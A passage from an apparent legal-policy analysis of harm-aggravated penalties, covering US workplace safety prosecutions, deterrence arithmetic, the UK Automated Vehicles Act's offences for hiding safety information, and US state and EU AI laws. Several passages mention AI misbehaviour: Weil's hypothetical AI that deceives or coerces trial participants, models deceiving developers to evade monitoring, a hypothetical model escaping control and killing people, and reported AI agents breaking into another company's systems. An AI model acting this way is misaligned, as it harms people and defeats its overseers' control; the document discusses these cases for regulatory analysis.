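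A higher maximum sentence would probably help, but it may not be enough. The vehicle-defects law allows 15 years in prison, but prosecutors had apparently never used it by 2021. Comparison with environmental law suggests that the need for harm and the lack of investigators matter too. The Environmental Protection Agency opened 199 criminal cases in 2023, more than the workplace crime has produced in its history, according to ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. Many environmental felonies require no injury, and the agency employs its own criminal investigators.

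California also combines felony charges for fatal safety violations with a bureau that prepares cases for local prosecutors. The New York Times found that the state prosecuted more workplace cases than all other states combined. Frances Schreiberg, who once ran the bureau, told Johnson that most prosecutors "don't perceive that killing a worker is a crime". Her staff trained prosecutors and gave them model search warrants. It is hard to tell how much of California's record comes from its law and how much from this work.

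### Charging other crimes instead

Because Congress has not strengthened the workplace crime, federal prosecutors have looked for other charges. In 2005 the Justice Department, OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency began a programme to find employers who had both broken environmental laws and endangered workers. Uhlmann writes that prosecutors usually charged felonies, such as knowing endangerment and obstruction of justice, some forms of which carry up to 20 years in prison. When he wrote, only one case under the programme had included a charge for the workplace crime.

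Keith Gordon-Smith, a contractor in Rochester, New York, had workers strip pipes from a building in 2007 while asbestos fell on them "like snow", as they later testified. He gave them no masks and denied that the material was asbestos. The workplace safety crime did not apply because nobody had died. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2011, mainly for environmental crimes.

In December 2015 the government extended the approach when the Department of Justice put its environmental crimes section in charge of workplace safety cases, including those about mines and farm workers, according to the department's *The Departments of Justice and Labor Announce Expansion of Worker Endangerment Initiative*. Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates wrote to all 93 chief federal prosecutors urging them to work with that section and to consider adding environmental charges and general charges such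 as obstruction.

Workplace prosecutions rose in the following years, but other things changed too, and the total does not separate out the cases the initiative produced. The approach also leaves out most fatal accidents because they involve no environmental crime.

### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

Federal policy changed again in May 2025, when *Executive Order 14294* (Trump, 2025) declared criminal enforcement of regulatory offences "disfavored". Its main criticism is that people can be convicted of breaking rules they had no reason to know about. It says prosecution is most appropriate for those who know the rule and choose to break it, "causing or risking substantial public harm".

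On its face, this still lets prosecutors charge an employer who wilfully breaks a safety standard and kills someone. The Economic Policy Institute's *President Trump signs executive order to minimize criminal penalties for violating regulations* objects that agencies already reserved criminal charges for such serious cases, so discouraging charges further would mainly protect serious offenders. The lack of referrals since then is consistent with that concern, but it could also be because the number of inspectors has fallen to a record low.

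The order told each agency to publish the factors it would consider before referring a case. The first factor in the Department of Labor's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) is whether an employee has died or suffered serious injury. The guidance applies to all the laws the department enforces, including the mining law, under which a wilful breach is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Officials may still refer a case without an injury, and the risk of harm is another factor. But the guidance could lead them in practice to refer only cases in which someone was hurt, even when the law does not require harm.

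Under the order, an agency that writes a new AI rule with criminal penalties should also state the required state of mind for each element of the offence. The order exempts rules related to national security, and this exemption might cover some rules on advanced AI.

### What a possible penalty costs in advance

A company deciding whether to break a rule faces two possible penalties, one for the breach and a heavier one if the breach does harm. Its expected penalty is:

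*d*·*b* + *q*·*c*·*A*

- *b* is the base penalty for the breach, and *d* is the chance that a regulator detects the breach and imposes it.
- *q* is the chance that the breach causes the harm.
- *A* is the aggravated penalty, and *c* is the chance that a court imposes it once the harm has happened.

Suppose a missing guard rail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker, and a death has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the maximum criminal fine of $500,000. The expected fine is then 1/1,000 × 1/10 × $500,000, or $50. If the guard rail costs $10,000, the maximum fine would have to be $100 million for the expected fine alone to justify buying it.

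A 1 in 10 chance is also a high estimate. Prosecutors took up 4% of eligible cases between 2003 and 2008. At that rate, the expected fine is $20, even if every prosecution ends in the maximum fine.

The first half of the formula, the expected civil penalty, is small too, but it can easily be larger than the second. The AFL-CIO calculates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. If the rail is missing for a year and any visit would bring the maximum civil penalty of $165,514, the expected penalty is about $870. At the average federal penalty for a serious violation, $4,678, it is about $24. Inspectors visit dangerous workplaces more often than that, so the expected penalties there are higher.

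The formula leaves out most of what a death costs a company, including compensation, lost work, higher insurance premiums and bad publicity. It also leaves out the fear of prison and the fact that most managers do not want to kill anyone. James Lastowka, a lawyer who advises employers, told Johnson he knew of no organisation that looked at the criminal penalties before deciding what to do. Richard Fiore, a former Labor Department lawyer, thought that even a misdemeanour prosecution was "a big deal for a company" because of the stigma. They may both be right, because a company can ignore a remote risk of prosecution when it sets its budget and still dread being prosecuted when it happens.

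Budgets affect safety. *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* (Barab, 2026) describes a case at Nippon Dynawave's paper mill in Washington State. In August 2025 an inspection firm reported that the walls of a chemical tank were dangerously thin and the tank had a high likelihood of failure. The mill's managers asked their parent company for money to replace it. After months of discussion, the parent told them to cut other spending first, and the managers gave priority to other projects. In May 2026 the tank burst, releasing 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid and killing 11 workers.

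The state fined the company $9.2 million, more than three times the state's previous record, and plans to refer the case to prosecutors. The citations included 43 wilful violations, one for each week the company kept using the tank after the warning. Counting by the week makes the base penalty grow for as long as the danger continues, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But deterrence still depends on the chance of detection, and the state seems to have discovered the warnings only after the deaths.

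### Punishing the act or the harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared penalties for dangerous acts with penalties for harm in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). Penalties for harm have two main advantages. The state does not have to know in advance which acts are dangerous, because the company, which often knows more, has a reason to work that out itself. The state also has fewer cases to handle, because most dangerous acts hurt nobody.

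The disadvantage of penalties for harm is that they have to be much larger than penalties for the act. If a breach does harm worth *H*, the expected penalty matches the expected harm only if the penalty for the harm is *H*/*c*. A penalty for the act needs to be only *q*·*H*/*d*, because it applies even when the breach harms no one. The table compares three breaches, each with an expected harm of $10,000, and assumes that *c* and *d* are both 1 in 10.

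| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Penalty needed for the act | Penalty needed for the harm | Expected penalty if the law caps the penalty for harm at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100 million | $50 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | $100,000 | $100 billion | 5 cents |

The cap therefore leaves half the expected penalty in the first row and almost none of it in the last. Raising the legal maximum would help only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell argued elsewhere that this is one reason to use prison, which does not depend on the offender's wealth. But a manager's lifespan limits how long a prison term can be. A large enough disaster might also leave no court able to punish anyone.

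AI is a difficult case for both methods. Developers often understand their systems better than regulators do, which favours penalties for harm. But the worst harms people fear from AI belong at the bottom of the table, where those penalties have the least effect. Penalties for dangerous acts could work there only if regulators can identify those acts. If regulators require the wrong tests, a company can pass them and still release a dangerous system.

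### Evidence from inspections and publicity

The best evidence on deterrence in workplace safety is about inspections. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They reported that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales.

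The same three economists later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Because these inspections were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to come from safer companies attracting fewer inspectors. But the studies cannot show how much of the effect came from fear of penalties, since inspectors also point out hazards and order companies to fix them.

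Matthew Johnson found a larger effect from publicity in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). From 2009 OSHA generally issued a press release when a company's proposed penalties passed a cut-off, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Companies just above the cut-off had behaved much like those just below it, so he could compare workplaces near the two groups. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

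This supports Fiore's view that companies fear bad publicity, and a conviction for killing a worker would normally attract plenty of it. But OSHA based its decision to issue a press release on the size of the penalty, and it could issue one when nobody had been hurt. Regulators can therefore use publicity well before anyone dies.

None of these studies tests a penalty that depends on harm. The effect of the federal workplace crime would be hard to measure, because prosecutors bring only a few cases a year among some 12 million workplaces. *When Workers Die* found at least 70 employers who avoided prosecution after a death and later broke the rules wilfully again, with more deaths. Without figures for similar employers who were prosecuted, this does not show that prosecution would have stopped them. The evidence for inspections and publicity is much stronger than the evidence for harm-aggravated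 offences, though this may only be because those offences are so seldom used.

### Weil's proposal to price catastrophe into smaller cases

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way for civil courts to deal with the bottom row of the table. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he starts from the problem that nobody can sue after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, a risk he calls uninsurable. A developer that expects to pay only for smaller harms will spend too little on preventing the largest ones.

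Weil would let courts add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophic one. In his main example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part, and the drug damages their health. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the developer also released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

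Punitive damages would depend on the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million. If the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a court case, punitive damages of $1 billion in that case would make the developer's expected payment $10 million too. The damages can increase with the risk, unlike a criminal fine with a fixed maximum.

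The proposal's main weakness is that the damages depend on the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. The damages would vary by the same factors, and a jury would have to choose a figure on very little evidence. Weil replies that somebody has to estimate the risk under any policy, and that regulators deciding which systems to allow face the same uncertainty. That is true, but a regulator can revise a rule as it learns more, whereas a single verdict might bankrupt a company.

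American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the trial patients had lost $5 million between them, $1 billion would be 200 times their loss. Courts have sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did, which gives Weil an argument. But they have not applied that reasoning to anything like a global catastrophe.

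The threat also works only if smaller cases are likely to happen first and reach a verdict. A developer facing a possible award of $1 billion would pay victims generously to settle, and might insist that they keep quiet. Each settlement would probably cost the developer much less than the risk Weil wants it to pay for. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance, so that a small company could not take large risks just because it has little to lose.

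### Whether the design encourages concealment

A penalty that depends on harm gives a company a strong reason to hide the harm or its part in it. What the company knew is easier to hide than a death at work, which employers must report to OSHA within eight hours. After two workers drowned in a collapsed trench in Massachusetts, the owner of Atlantic Drain Services forged employees' signatures to make it look as if they had taken safety courses, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Crimes Against Workers Database*. Allan Elias, the fertiliser plant owner, had similarly faked his safety permit.

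Penalties for the breach itself can also encourage concealment, and they do so all the time, not only after an accident. But a company has more at stake just after a fatal accident, when it may face a prosecution that altering a record could prevent.

Lesser injuries are easier to hide than deaths. Employers reported nearly 3.1 million work-related injuries and illnesses in 2024, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true number in private industry at 5 million to 7.5 million. The federal crime does not cover injuries, so it cannot be why they go unreported. But extending it to serious injuries, as reformers want, would give employers another reason not to report them.

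A law that requires a wilful breach can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. For example, the inspection report on Nippon Dynawave's tank is now the main evidence against the company. Deliberately avoiding the truth is no defence, but that rule is hard to apply to a company that never had a particular reason to check.

Federal law partly makes up for this, because an employer who has caused a death risks a far longer sentence by forging a record than by telling the truth. It does less to deter a company from staying silent when no law requires a report.

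Failure to report harm would be a greater problem with AI. Colleagues and the emergency services see a death on a building site, but the only record connecting a chatbot to a user's death may be a conversation log on the developer's servers. A harm-aggravated offence for AI would therefore depend on a duty to keep such records and report serious incidents, with a penalty for not reporting that exceeds what the company could gain by staying silent.

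## The British offence for self-driving vehicle companies that hide safety information

Britain has passed a harm-aggravated offence for an AI product, but it is not yet in force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information about a self-driving vehicle or withholds information it has to provide. The maximum prison sentence is five years, rising to 14 if a vehicle later has the kind of accident that the information would have warned about and someone dies or is seriously injured. A company faces an unlimited fine.

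Prosecutors do not have to prove that honest disclosure would have prevented the accident, so the Act avoids much of the difficulty with causation that arises with other harm-aggravated offences.

### A crime of misleading the regulator

The Act lets the Transport Secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, such as the manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture, that is responsible for keeping it to that standard. If the vehicle travels with nobody inside who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

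Officials will depend heavily on what these companies tell them, in the safety case (the evidence a company submits to show that its vehicle is safe) and in answers to later questions. In their final report of January 2022, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission therefore recommended new crimes of dishonesty towards the regulator. They thought existing crimes, such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps, particularly when nobody had died. But they did not want companies to be prosecuted whenever a vehicle did something for which a human driver would be prosecuted, because they hoped companies would report mistakes and learn from them. Of the 73 people and organisations that commented on the overall plan, 49 agreed with it and one, the developer Oxbotica, rejected it outright.

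Section 24 covers three kinds of conduct:

- giving the government false or misleading information, even if nobody asked for it
- failing to provide information that a regulation or an official notice requires
- destroying, suppressing or altering required information in order to keep the truth from the government.

Anyone can commit the offence of destroying information, including an engineer who deletes a test log. Only companies that are in the scheme or applying to join it can commit the other two offences, according to the Act's official *Explanatory Notes* (2024).

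The information must be relevant to safety, meaning it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Some companies wanted a more specific definition, but the Law Commissions replied that any list would soon be out of date, though they wanted regulators to publish guidance. The Commissions' examples of wrongdoing included misreporting test results and installing a "defeat device", which makes a system behave differently in tests than on the road.

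Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew its information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Two consultees argued that once a company raised this defence, prosecutors should have to disprove it, as they must under British medicines law. The Law Commissions rejected the idea because only the company knows what precautions it took. Someone who destroys information cannot use this defence, but prosecutors must prove that person's intention.

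The Law Commissions also decided against a general duty to volunteer new safety information, because it would be hard to say when a suspicion had become knowledge that a company should disclose. Instead, they expected the regulator to question companies regularly, including by asking openly about any other safety concerns. The Act would still let the government make regulations requiring regular reports. Germany already requires checks of its most highly automated vehicles every 90 days, with the results sent to the authorities.

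### From the missing information to the death

To get the higher penalty under section 25, prosecutors must prove an offence under section 24 and then three more things:

1. Accurate information would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk that vehicles using a particular self-driving feature would have a particular kind of dangerous incident.
2. A vehicle using that feature had an incident of that kind.
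3. The incident killed or seriously injured someone.

A dangerous incident is one of a type that carries an obvious risk of serious injury. If the base breach was destroying information, prosecutors must also prove that the destruction kept accurate information from the government. So an engineer who deletes a log after a colleague has sent the government a copy is not guilty of the aggravated offence.

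The Law Commissions had proposed a similar three-part test because a company might hide a problem many years before anyone died, with many other events in between. Section 25 does not require prosecutors to prove what officials would have done with the missing information, how the company would have responded, or that this would have prevented the crash. They would have to prove all three under the but-for test that the US Supreme Court applied in *Burrage*.

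In the Law Commissions' main example, a company runs two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian. Both suggest that the vehicle's sensors work badly at night, and the company hides the results. Because of this fault, a vehicle hits a tree at night and the people inside die. The Law Commissions thought the aggravated offence should apply, even though neither test involved a tree. But they thought it should not apply to a death during the day, even if the regulator would have kept the vehicle off the road after seeing the results.

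The test is therefore easier to meet than the but-for test in some cases and harder in others:

| Crash | Would disclosure have prevented it? | Does section 25 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| At night, and the regulator would have refused authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| At night, and nobody knows what the regulator would have done | Unknown | Yes, unless the company proves its defence |
| By day, and the regulator would have refused authorisation | Yes | No |
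| At night, after the company has replaced the faulty sensors | Probably not | Probably not, because of the defence |

The third row resembles the German rule that a death must come from the specific danger that makes the base breach a crime.

The Act does not define how broad a "kind" of incident is. Suppose a tyre bursts at night and the vehicle hits a tree. The crash is of the kind disclosed by the hidden results if that kind is *crashes at night*, but not if it is *crashes at night because the sensors miss something*. The Law Commissions' example favours the narrower reading, because the hidden fault in that example caused the crash. But the Act does not separately state that the hidden fault must cause the crash, so the courts may have to decide.

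Section 25 raises the penalty only if the dishonesty came before the accident, whereas the American vehicle-defects law raises it for lying about a defect that has already killed someone. A false report about an accident, like the one Cruise submitted, could therefore lead to the higher penalty under section 25 only if a similar accident followed.

### When hiding the information no longer matters

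A company can avoid conviction under section 25 by proving that its breach of section 24 had "no significant continuing effect" on the risk of the incident by the time the incident happened. Suppose a company hides its poor night-time results and installs much better sensors a year later. If a vehicle then crashes at night, the company can argue that the old results were no longer relevant to the risk. It could make a similar argument if it had confessed and the regulator had knowingly let the vehicles stay on the road.

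This defence probably brings back part of the question about causation. A company could argue that the regulator would have authorised the vehicle anyway, so hiding the results never affected the risk. The word "continuing" suggests that Parliament was mainly thinking of effects that had ended, but an effect that never existed is not continuing either. The company would have to prove its claim, and a jury might wonder why it hid results that would have made no difference.

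### Deaths the company may not have caused

A company can still be punished under section 25 for a death that would have happened anyway. Suppose a fleet has 10 fatal crashes at night because of a fault its developer hid. If the developer had disclosed the fault, the regulator would have required a change that prevented four of the crashes, but nobody can tell which four.

Hiding the fault raised the number of fatal crashes from six to 10, so there is a 40% chance that it caused any given crash. Prosecutors using the but-for test would probably fail in all 10 cases, but under section 25 they could succeed in all 10. The defence would not help the developer, because hiding the fault increased the number of fatal crashes. A court could therefore convict the developer over six deaths that its dishonesty did not cause.

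One reply is that the developer created this uncertainty. If it had disclosed the fault, we would know how the regulator responded. It seems fairer for the missing evidence to count against the developer than in its favour. This is a good argument for making the company prove its defence, but a weaker one for giving an individual a longer prison sentence over a death that the breach probably did not cause. Section 25 sets no minimum sentence, so a judge could allow for the doubt.

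Some developers objected to letting luck affect the penalty. Five AI told the Law Commissions that the penalty should depend on the risk a company created and not on one unlucky result. Mobileye thought it should depend on the company's state of mind and on what information was missing. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, accepted that punishing bad outcomes more heavily was irrational but called this irrationality "part of our natural human moral compass". It would have preferred to leave the outcome for the judge to consider at sentencing.

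The Law Commissions replied that the charge should include the death, because leaving it until sentencing would sideline the victim. They also expected that, without an aggravated offence, the public would press for manslaughter charges, which depend on vaguer tests and leave more to the jury's judgment.

These are reasons to mention the death in the charge, but they do not show that the maximum sentence has to depend on it. Parliament could have set a 14-year maximum for hiding evidence of a serious danger, whether or not anyone was hurt, much as the US Congress did for dangerously adulterated drugs. Section 25 also has no threshold for how much greater the hidden risk must be. A company that leaves out evidence of a slightly higher risk could face the same maximum as one that hides a deadly fault, if someone happens to be killed in each case.

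The test at least requires a connection between what the company hid and the accident. It is met only if a reasonable person who had seen the missing information would have foreseen a greater risk of that kind of accident. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish advocates, "reluctantly" supported the test because it requires this connection. This requirement is close to the German one of negligence about the death, although a company can be guilty under section 25 even if it did not notice the danger.

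### How heavy the penalties are

The Law Commissions left the maximum sentences to the government. They compared the basic offence to breaches of medicines law, which carry up to two years in prison, and Parliament set the maximum at five years. They compared the aggravated offence to causing death by dangerous driving, which then carried up to 14 years. Parliament set the maximum at 14 years, but by then the maximum for the driving offence had risen to life imprisonment.

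A dangerous driver who seriously injures someone, however, faces up to five years in prison, while section 25 allows up to 14 years for a serious injury, the same as for a death.

The government can also impose monetary penalties on companies without prosecuting them. A company cannot receive both a monetary penalty and a conviction under section 24 or 25 for the same conduct, according to the *Explanatory Notes*.

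### The nominated individual and senior managers

The Act lets the government require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information the company provides. If the company breaks section 24, section 26 makes the nominated individual guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The court ignores the company's due-diligence defence when deciding whether the individual is guilty. A nominated individual who failed to check a report properly could therefore be guilty even if the company is innocent because it had good systems.

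The Law Commissions expected nominated individuals to record the checks they had made before signing a safety case. They pointed to California, where the person who signs an application to put automated vehicles on public roads must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the application is correct.

Section 27 makes senior managers guilty if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it, which includes deliberately ignoring it. The original proposal covered directors and similar officers, and would also have made them liable for neglect. The developer Wayve pointed out that some of its most senior people were technical experts who managed nobody, while Five AI said that a finance director might know little about safety. The Act therefore covers anyone with a significant role in deciding how the company, or the relevant part of it, is run. Careless managers are not guilty unless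 they are also the nominated individual.

Junior employees are not guilty merely because they know about a lie and say nothing. The Law Commissions thought it would be too demanding to prosecute people who stayed silent for fear of losing their jobs. But an employee who destroys evidence can be guilty under section 24, and one who lies for gain may be guilty of fraud.

It is less clear whether nominated individuals and senior managers can face the 14-year maximum. The Law Commissions wanted the aggravated offence to apply to them. Sections 26 and 27 don't mention section 25, but they make the individual guilty of the section 24 offence, and section 25 applies to any "person" who has committed that offence. The aggravated offence therefore seems to cover individuals. However, the *Explanatory Notes* describe it as one that a regulated company commits. A nominated individual therefore cannot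 know whether a careless check could lead to five years in prison or 14.

### Other offences in the Act that depend on a death

The Act creates several other harm-aggravated offences, all of which require proof that the vehicle or its use caused the harm. Under section 53, someone who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, and without an authorised system and a licensed operator, faces up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone.

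Section 54 of the Act sets the same maximums for a person in charge of an automated vehicle who switches on self-driving when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state. It also covers people who endanger road users, for example by tampering with a traffic sign. They face up to 14 years in prison if this makes an automated vehicle break a traffic law and, as a result, kill or seriously injure someone.

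A user who sends out an unauthorised vehicle that kills someone can therefore get a longer sentence than an executive who hides a fatal fault in thousands of vehicles. Section 25's looser causal link is a reason for its lower maximum, but the tampering offence requires stricter proof and has the same 14-year maximum.

### Not yet in force

In June 2026, none of the Act's rules on authorising vehicles and hiding safety information were in force. The government cannot authorise a vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year, according to its *UK government consults on safety principles for automated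 vehicles*.

Other parts of the scheme have moved faster. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for self-driving passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. A week later, companies could apply to join a pilot scheme for taxi and bus services, the first of which were due to carry passengers by the end of the year. Self-driving taxis could therefore be on British roads before sections 24 and 25 apply. If a company in the pilot hid a fault before then, prosecutors would have to rely on older laws, such as those on fraud and workplace safety, in which the Law Commissions had found gaps.

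### What a version for general-purpose AI would need

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. A similar offence for these models would first need a regulator with a right to information about their safety. If nobody has a right to see a bad test result, a developer that keeps it private has not withheld anything it was required to disclose.

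The British vehicle regulator will be able to demand documents, apply for search warrants, and require a company to produce current or former staff for interview, even if those staff have no other connection with the United Kingdom. Prosecutors generally will not be able to use a person's answers against them, except in a case about hidden safety information.

An AI regulator would also need the power to require tests. A company that has never tested its vehicles at night has no poor results to hide, and neither does a developer that has never checked whether its model gives dangerous medical advice. The vehicle regulator can refuse authorisation until a company has done the tests. If AI developers did not need permission to release a model, the law would have to require the tests in some other way.

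Many AI developers are based abroad, so the law would have to deal with what they tell foreign regulators. The Law Commissions considered a manufacturer that lies to the Dutch authorities about its tests and then relies on their approval in Britain. Their proposed offence would not cover that lie, but the British regulator could ask the manufacturer to confirm that the information it gave the Dutch was true. If the manufacturer falsely confirmed it, it would commit the offence in Britain.

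Deciding what counts as the same kind of incident would also be harder. Suppose a developer hides tests showing that its chatbot sometimes encourages teenagers to harm themselves during long conversations. If the chatbot later encourages an adult to do so, the case resembles the crash into the tree, because the same fault has harmed someone the tests did not cover. If the chatbot tells a patient to take a fatal dose of medicine, the case is more like the crash by day. But if the law defined the kind of incident as *harmful advice*, both cases would count. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by listing the kinds of incident that developers have to test for and report.

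The test would help less with proving that the incident led to the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that disclosure would have stopped the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but they would still have to prove that the user died *as a result of* what it wrote. This is usually easy when a car hits someone, but much harder when a person who was already suicidal talks to a chatbot for months and then dies, or when a criminal uses a model's advice to plan an attack.

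Finally, the law would have to identify the company responsible. A public register will list a responsible company for every authorised vehicle, and the vehicle's authorisation will specify where and in what circumstances it may drive itself. A general-purpose model may reach the public through many other companies, each of which can change its instructions or train it further. If one of them removed a safeguard, an original developer that had hidden a fault could argue that the fault no longer significantly affected the risk. The developer could release a corrected version, but it could not make people who had downloaded the original model replace their copies.

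## What AI laws and proposals count as harm, and what penalty follows

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The penalties are civil, and none of the laws raises the maximum when a model kills someone. The laws mainly use harm to define which incidents a developer must report. Italy's government, members of Britain's House of Lords and Florida's attorney general have proposed criminal offences.

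### Three states, one definition of catastrophe

The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for any of these breaches:

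- failing to publish or submit a required document, such as its plan for managing catastrophic risks
- making a materially false or misleading statement about those risks or its plan
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own plan.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect, has the same list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds failure to hire an independent auditor to that list.

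| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

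- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The version of the New York bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The amendment lowered that threshold but also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the earlier version, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and a later one $30 million.

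### When a model kills someone

Developers must report harm on this catastrophic scale, but they must also report some smaller incidents, even if only one person is injured. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a death or injury that results from someone stealing, changing or gaining unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But if a chatbot working normally gives a patient fatal medical advice, the developer probably doesn't have to report it.

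Suppose a large developer promises in its plan to test whether its models might evade control, but skips the test and releases a model that escapes and kills 60 people. California could seek up to $1 million for breaking the plan, and up to another $1 million if the developer failed to report the incident. If the developer reports on time, the maximum stays at $1 million despite the deaths.

All three laws base the penalty on the "severity of the violation", so a court might still consider the deaths when setting the amount, much as a judge considers a sentencing factor. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

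If the developer had followed its plan, it would owe no penalty under SB 53, however many people died. Victims could still sue under other laws. Developers write these plans themselves, so they have a reason to promise little, although each plan must cover ten listed topics. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the section on penalties does not mention these developers.

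The only near miss the three laws cover is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened during a test designed to provoke it. New York's original bill, as published by Counsel Stack, was broader. It included a critical failure of technical controls, if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

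The narrower definition may leave out serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the break-in.

### The European Union's lower threshold

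The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires reports of much smaller harms. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

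The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Fines under the EU AI Act are administrative. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it does not rise if someone is hurt. When authorities set the fine, they consider the consequences of the breach, including how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally and what it did to limit the harm. The maximum is the same for general-purpose models, but the only factors the Act lists for setting the fine are the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It does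 not mention damage separately.

A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. That leaves authorities room to fine a fatal breach much more than a harmless one, which is hard to do under California's $1 million cap.

### The bill that tied penalties to harm

California nearly adopted a civil version of a harm-aggravated offence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state could have sought the main penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

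Any injury was enough for the penalty, even though the duty of care concerned catastrophes. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. If a violation caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, the state could have asked a court to order the developer to comply, but could not have sought this penalty.

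The governor vetoed the bill, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 sets a much lower maximum penalty, but it lets the state seek penalties before anyone is in danger.

### Italy's crime of omitting safety measures

Italy has chosen criminal law. Law 132/2025 told the government to align national law with the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 the government drafted a new crime, article 437-bis, which would directly follow article 437, the workplace safety crime in the ThyssenKrupp case.

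The base breach is failing to adopt technical safety measures or adequate human oversight for a high-risk AI system. According to Decode39's *AI Italy goes criminal*, this is a crime only if the failure endangers life or public safety. That makes it an endangerment offence, narrower than article 437, which requires no danger.

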